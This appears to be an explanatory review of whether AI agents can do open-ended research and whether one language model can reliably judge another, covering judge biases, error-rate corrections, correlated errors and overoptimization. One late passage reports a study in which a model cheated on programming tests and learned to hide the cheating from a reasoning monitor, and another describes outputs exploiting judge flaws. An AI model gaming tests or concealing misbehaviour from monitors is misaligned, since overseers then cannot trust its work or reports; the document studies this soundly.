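TasteVal and the study by Kirgis and colleagues both tested Claude Opus 4.8. On TasteVal, its compute multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, which put it roughly level with the best experts. In the other study, reviewers firmly rejected both of its papers. Since the model was the same, the difference must come mainly from the tasks and the standards. Some of it comes from how long the humans worked, since TasteVal's experts had at most five days, while the unpublished papers came from months of work.

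The rest probably comes from what the agent has to decide. In TasteVal and the experiments of Foster and colleagues, someone else chose the problem, the data and the measure of success. The agent can search combinations of known techniques, and the score shows whether it is making progress. In open-ended research, the agent must also decide what counts as evidence, and whether a failed experiment refutes an idea or just tested it badly.

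Past papers may be a poor guide to those decisions. They mostly report what worked and rarely describe how researchers abandoned one approach and started again, so an agent that learned from them has seen few examples of recovering from failure. This could explain the behaviour Kirgis and colleagues observed, although they didn't test this explanation.

A truly new method also has no record of earlier results, so an agent's expectations about it are extrapolations, like the loan model's forecasts for seasonal workers. The agent can quickly correct a wrong expectation if a test takes ten minutes, but it has to rely on judgement for much longer if the test takes thousands of processor-hours and gives a noisy answer. The boundary between the two kinds of work isn't sharp, though, because a useful new method can consist entirely of old parts.

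### Is the gap closing?

The argument that the gap is closing rests on how fast the newest models have improved. Opus 4.8 did not beat the best human attempts on TasteVal, but Opus 5.5 did. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of any model's submissions altered a known component, and such submissions have become more common since. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026).

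Models may also be getting better at learning from practice, which Kirgis and colleagues identified as a weakness. They cited a test in which models such as Opus 4.8 did not improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts with notes on what they had learned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially, over ten games. A research agent also needs to learn from its failed attempts, though a board game gives much clearer feedback than a research project.

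Nearly all the measured progress is on tasks with quick and reliable scores, which is a reason to doubt that these agents can do new research. METR thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On the SDPO test, newer models did better mainly because they had already seen the answer.

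The evidence so far supports a trend in agents' ability to improve scores, but not in their ability to do open-ended research. Measuring a trend requires giving similar tests to successive models, and the open-ended tests cover only one published method and two unpublished questions. A model trained after a test's answer appears also can't show that it would have found the answer itself. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. Evidence from inside the companies is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

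Forecasts of AI progress are sensitive to this missing trend. Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent rate of improvement they measured into one forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the skills they didn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the skills they did measure.

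It also matters how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Companies can gain a lot by making existing systems faster and cheaper, and success at this is easy to measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training program needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. But Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that the slowest part of research limits the speed of the whole. If agents did half of the work 100 times faster but didn't help with the other half, research would go only about twice as fast.

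## Can one learned model reliably judge another?

Research agents produce more programs, papers and claims than people have time to check, and their write-ups can overstate the results. Many teams therefore use a second language model to check the work. A judge model is a learned model that scores or ranks another model's output. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use its verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training, so a judge's mistakes can affect later models as well as test results.

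### How a judge works and how people test it

A judge receives the task, the answer or answers, and usually some criteria or a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 4,950 for 100. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge changes.

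Scores also tend to be coarser than they look. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. A comparison with human grades showed that its scores separated only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, so a rise from 7 to 9 meant little.

To test a judge, people grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its scores. The same paper cites a 2023 result in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Because experts also disagree, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a judge if it agrees with experts about as much as they agree with one another.

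They have not yet run that test on their own system, an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They compared five judges only with each other, and they warn that judges can agree and still be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 reference items and a model calibrated on those experts labeled the other 39, so agreement with the reference labels partly measures how well one model agrees with another.

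### Order, instability and leniency

Judges show the same order effects as the models that predicted research outcomes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured whichever answer came second. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and call a changed verdict a tie, which doubles the number of queries. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including a preference for longer answers, and found that even models that were strong for their time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them.

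A judge can also give different verdicts on identical input. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) used one to check whether database code still did the same thing after a model translated it for another system. The judge's verdict changed on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If each item was judged twice, one verdict in every contradictory pair was wrong, so at least 8.1% of all the verdicts were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because the judge could also make the same mistake both times.

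Judges tend to be lenient as well. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, asked 11 models whether answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and writing were correct. Every model called too many answers correct, exceeding the true share by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from others. The 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models could to some extent recognise their own text, and suggested that this recognition might cause the preference. But a strong model may also choose its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that comparing the scores a judge gives itself and others can't separate self-preference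 from a real difference in quality.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated them by using questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

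These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such cases, and it correctly chooses its own answer in all 96. It also wrongly chooses its own answer in about 3 of the other 4, so 96 of its 99 choices in its own favour are correct. Its average accuracy is high, but it is least reliable on the questions it can't answer itself. Letting the models reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

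A model that chooses its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouring itself either. If it makes a mistake in a calculation, it may repeat the mistake when it checks the calculation, and would then accept the same wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Self-preference is then only the difference between how often the judge chooses its own inferior answer and how often it chooses the other model's. The table shows the results for one family of models on open-ended requests.

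| Judge | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model chose almost at random, and the control removed all of its apparent bias. The larger models chose their own worse answers less often, but more of those choices remained unexplained. When four earlier studies were repeated, about half of the results lost statistical significance. Even the remaining excess might not come from self-recognition, because a judge may be more likely to accept its own mistakes than others'. This part of the study also relied on a majority vote of three other language models to determine which answer was worse.

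Tests of newer models have found no self-preference. Bansal and colleagues checked whether language models were too optimistic about machine learning experiments they had proposed themselves. Compared with other models judging the same ideas, the models overrated their own by only 0.01 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.08). DeShong and colleagues found no judge that met their criterion for favouring its own model family. Self-preference seems a smaller danger than early reports suggested, at least for judging experiments.

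### Correcting a judge with known error rates

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how often another model is right. Let p be the true share of good answers. The true-positive rate is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that it passes. The judge then passes

observed pass rate = p · (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) · (false-positive rate)

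Solving for p gives

p = (observed pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose people check a sample and find that the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the judge then passes 70% of a new batch, the estimated share of good answers is (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 66.7%.

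Suppose the next batch comes from a newer model whose bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge passes 50% of them. The true share of good answers is still 66.7%, but the judge passes 0.667 × 0.9 + 0.333 × 0.5 = 76.7% of all answers, and the old correction turns this into 77.8%. The model appears to have improved by 11 points although it hasn't, and the corrected figure is further from the truth than the raw one.

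The judge hasn't changed, but its error rates are averages over a different kind of answer from the ones it now receives, just as the loan model's error rate was an average over one kind of applicant. The correction also magnifies any mismatch, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. A difference of 0.6 increases an error in the pass rate by two-thirds, while a difference of 0.1 multiplies it by ten.

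*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how a judge model's errors can reverse a comparison between two other models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of a third model, Mistral Large, made Gemma appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. The difference between Mistral's true- and false-positive rates was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

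Using separate human labels for each model put the correct model ahead, but the estimated lead was about 14 points, still three times too large. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ widely. This requires human labels for outputs from every model in the comparison, so the judge reduces labeling work by less.

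### Judges trained on older answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of shift directly in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, that older, weaker models had given to difficult mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer, stronger models. All nine combinations of base model and training method did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

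Stronger models may simply make mistakes that are harder to spot, so the researchers also trained judges on newer answers and compared both versions on the same test. The newer judges did better in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and lost little when judging older answers. Accuracy was also up to 10 points lower on questions absent from the training data than on new answers to questions it included.

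A model that predicts when a judge will go wrong can have the same weakness. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), the most flexible of these predictors had an AUROC of 0.93 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.75 on benchmarks it had not seen. The researchers attribute the drop to details that mattered only in the familiar data.

### Assuming only bounds on the errors

The correction above treats the judge's error rates as exact, but a team with 50 human labels knows them only roughly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes only that each rate lies within a range.

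The range for each of the judge's error rates comes from a small set of answers that both people and the judge have labeled. Suppose the judge caught 18 of 20 real failures. With no other information, there is a 75% probability that its true rate of catching failures lies between about 78% and 94%. If it caught 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 87% to 92%. The method then searches for the failure rate and judge error rates that make all the labels most probable, including thousands from the judge alone, while keeping the error rates within their ranges. The ranges prevent a few unlucky labels from leading to absurd conclusions about the judge.

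The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the standard methods. A version that sets separate ranges for cases where the judge is more or less confident cut the error by up to about 30%. If the remaining error comes mainly from sampling, a 30% cut is equivalent to adding about 43% more human labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

Each range has about a one-in-four chance of missing the true rate, which would bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less random error. The method also assumes that the human-labeled answers come from the same model as the rest. Ranges set from an older model's answers would be no safer than the fixed rates in the example above.

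### The most that a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges does little to reduce the number of human labels an evaluation needs, even if the judge gives millions of verdicts and human labels are used to correct its bias.

A standard way to combine the two sources starts from the judge's average score on a large set of answers. It then adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on a small set that both have labeled:

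estimate = (judge's average on the large set) + (average of human score − judge score on the small set)

The second part removes the judge's bias, but the small set limits how precisely anyone can measure it. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of human labels needed for a given precision is at least

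labels with the judge = (1 − r²) · labels without it

The researchers proved that no unbiased method does better if people label a random sample and each answer is either right or wrong. They also proved that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, then r² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the labels.

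In this invented example, a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. The first three judges are also right 90% of the time.

| The judge's mistakes on 100 answers | Agreement with the truth | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 of the 90 good answers | 90% | 56% |
| Rejects 5 good answers and passes 5 bad ones | 90% | 80% |
| Passes all 10 bad answers | 90% | 100% |
| Rejects 1 good answer and passes 1 bad one | 98% | 21% |

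The first row comes close to the limit. The judge rejects 20 answers, of which only 10 are bad, so people still have to find out what share of its rejections are right. Generally, a good model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes just as many of its own hides them. The judge in the third row provides no information because it passes every answer, yet its 90% agreement would look impressive in a report.

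High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 more. Each extra right answer contradicts the judge, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95. With 85% agreement, a judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

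In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was usually well below half. It exceeded half only when strong models judged much weaker ones, or by a small amount when a judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts on a somewhat weaker model. The theorem doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as Shen and colleagues' method, but the gains from those methods have also been modest. The theorem also applies to human judges, so labels from poorly instructed crowdworkers are of little use when the model is more accurate than they are.

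### Why a panel of judges can fail together

Adding more judges would help a lot if they made different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 98% of the time. But language models, like the two triage models that were often wrong together, share many mistakes, partly because they learn from much of the same text.

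Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of leaderboard results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on a question with three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

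*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' ability. A judge tends to accept the errors it would have made itself, which is one reason its false-positive rate can rise from 0.3 to 0.5 when it moves to another model. Models' mistakes were also becoming more alike as the models improved, so choosing a judge from another company is only a partial remedy.

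Suppose that each judge on a panel is still right 80% of the time, but all the judges are wrong together on 15% of cases and their other errors are independent. The majority verdict of three judges is then right 84% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 85%. The shared errors also make agreement misleading. Unanimous verdicts from three judges are wrong 17% of the time, compared with 1.5% if all their errors were independent.

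### Choosing the winner by its score

So far the judge has only scored existing outputs. A team that uses the scores to choose among many outputs tends to pick those that the judge overrates.

Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus independent noise, where the two vary in the same way and are measured from their averages. If the winner scores 4, quality and noise each account for half of that on average, so the winner's expected true quality is 2 above average. The selection can still be useful, but the winning score is a bad estimate of the winner's quality.

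In the table below, quality and noise follow bell curves, and the unit is one standard deviation of quality. The last column adds a flaw in the judge. One in every 1,000 outputs has only average quality but contains something that makes the judge give it the highest possible score.

| Candidates | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | True lead if one output in 1,000 fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
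| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

If the judge's errors are pure noise, searching through more outputs always helps, although the winner's score exaggerates its quality more. A judge with the rare flaw also benefits from more searching at first, but eventually the search does harm because it will almost certainly include an output that exploits the flaw. Selecting the outputs that score highest is itself a distribution shift, so testing the judge on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably not reveal the problem.

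Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a model with six billion parameters stand in for human raters and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then selected or trained a language model's answers to please the smaller judges. The smaller judges' scores kept rising, while the score from the stand-in rose and then fell. When they chose the best of n answers, the true gain followed

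gain = d · (α − β · d)

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each judge. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Selection could go further before the gain fell when the judge was larger and had more training data. Because the stand-in for people was itself a model, the experiment directly shows how far a judge's scores can diverge from the scores of the model it imitates, not from people's opinions.

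Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this becomes severe. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. If extreme judging errors are rare enough, and errors are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the answers. If extreme errors are common enough, a model can get an arbitrarily high score without being any better than at the start. Extreme errors seemed rare enough in the judges they tested, but they warn that this may not be true of future judges.

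A model can also learn during training to evade its judge. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to read the reasoning of another model that was learning to program. The judge detected many cases in which the other model cheated on its tests. When the researchers penalised the reasoning that the judge flagged, the model kept cheating but eventually learned not to mention it in its reasoning, so the judge flagged it less often.

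### Checks that don't depend on a judge's opinion

The main reply to these results is that judging an answer can be much easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes a minute. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical limit on the saving rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20.

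Whether judges have this advantage depends on the task. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging them, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across models. Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between solving an individual question and judging an answer to it, once they controlled for whether that answer was correct. A model could solve a problem and still accept someone else's wrong solution. Making the judge write its own answer first and use it as a reference strengthened the link considerably. But this also makes the verdict depend more on the judge's own knowledge, so it can't help with a problem the judge gets wrong.

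Some tasks can be checked without a judge. A proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, a computer can run a program against tests, and a team can run an experiment instead of asking a model to predict the result. Grynets and colleagues ran the translated database code and compared its behaviour with that of the original system. They could show that 108 of the 216 pieces of code were correct, fewer than the translation system had reported as successes. Their project also used a judge, whose 1,802 calls cost more than twice as much as translating the same files.

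Outside checks also have gaps. A proof checker confirms a statement as written, which may not be what its writer meant. Tests miss any fault they don't exercise, and an agent that can see them may write code that passes only those tests. Reporting the best of many noisy experiments exaggerates the gain, as in the SDPO test. Experiments also can't show whether a research question was worth asking or whether they tested the idea fairly. The agents in the open-ended studies did worst on these judgments.

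A team can use these checks to monitor its judge even when it can't test every proposal. Suppose the judge rates 1,000 proposed experiments and the team can run 100. Running the 100 with the highest scores will probably find the most successes, but it can't show how many good ideas the judge rejected. If the team instead runs the top 80 and 20 chosen at random from the rest, it gives up a few likely successes but gets a rough estimate of that number. A bank could do the same by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse.
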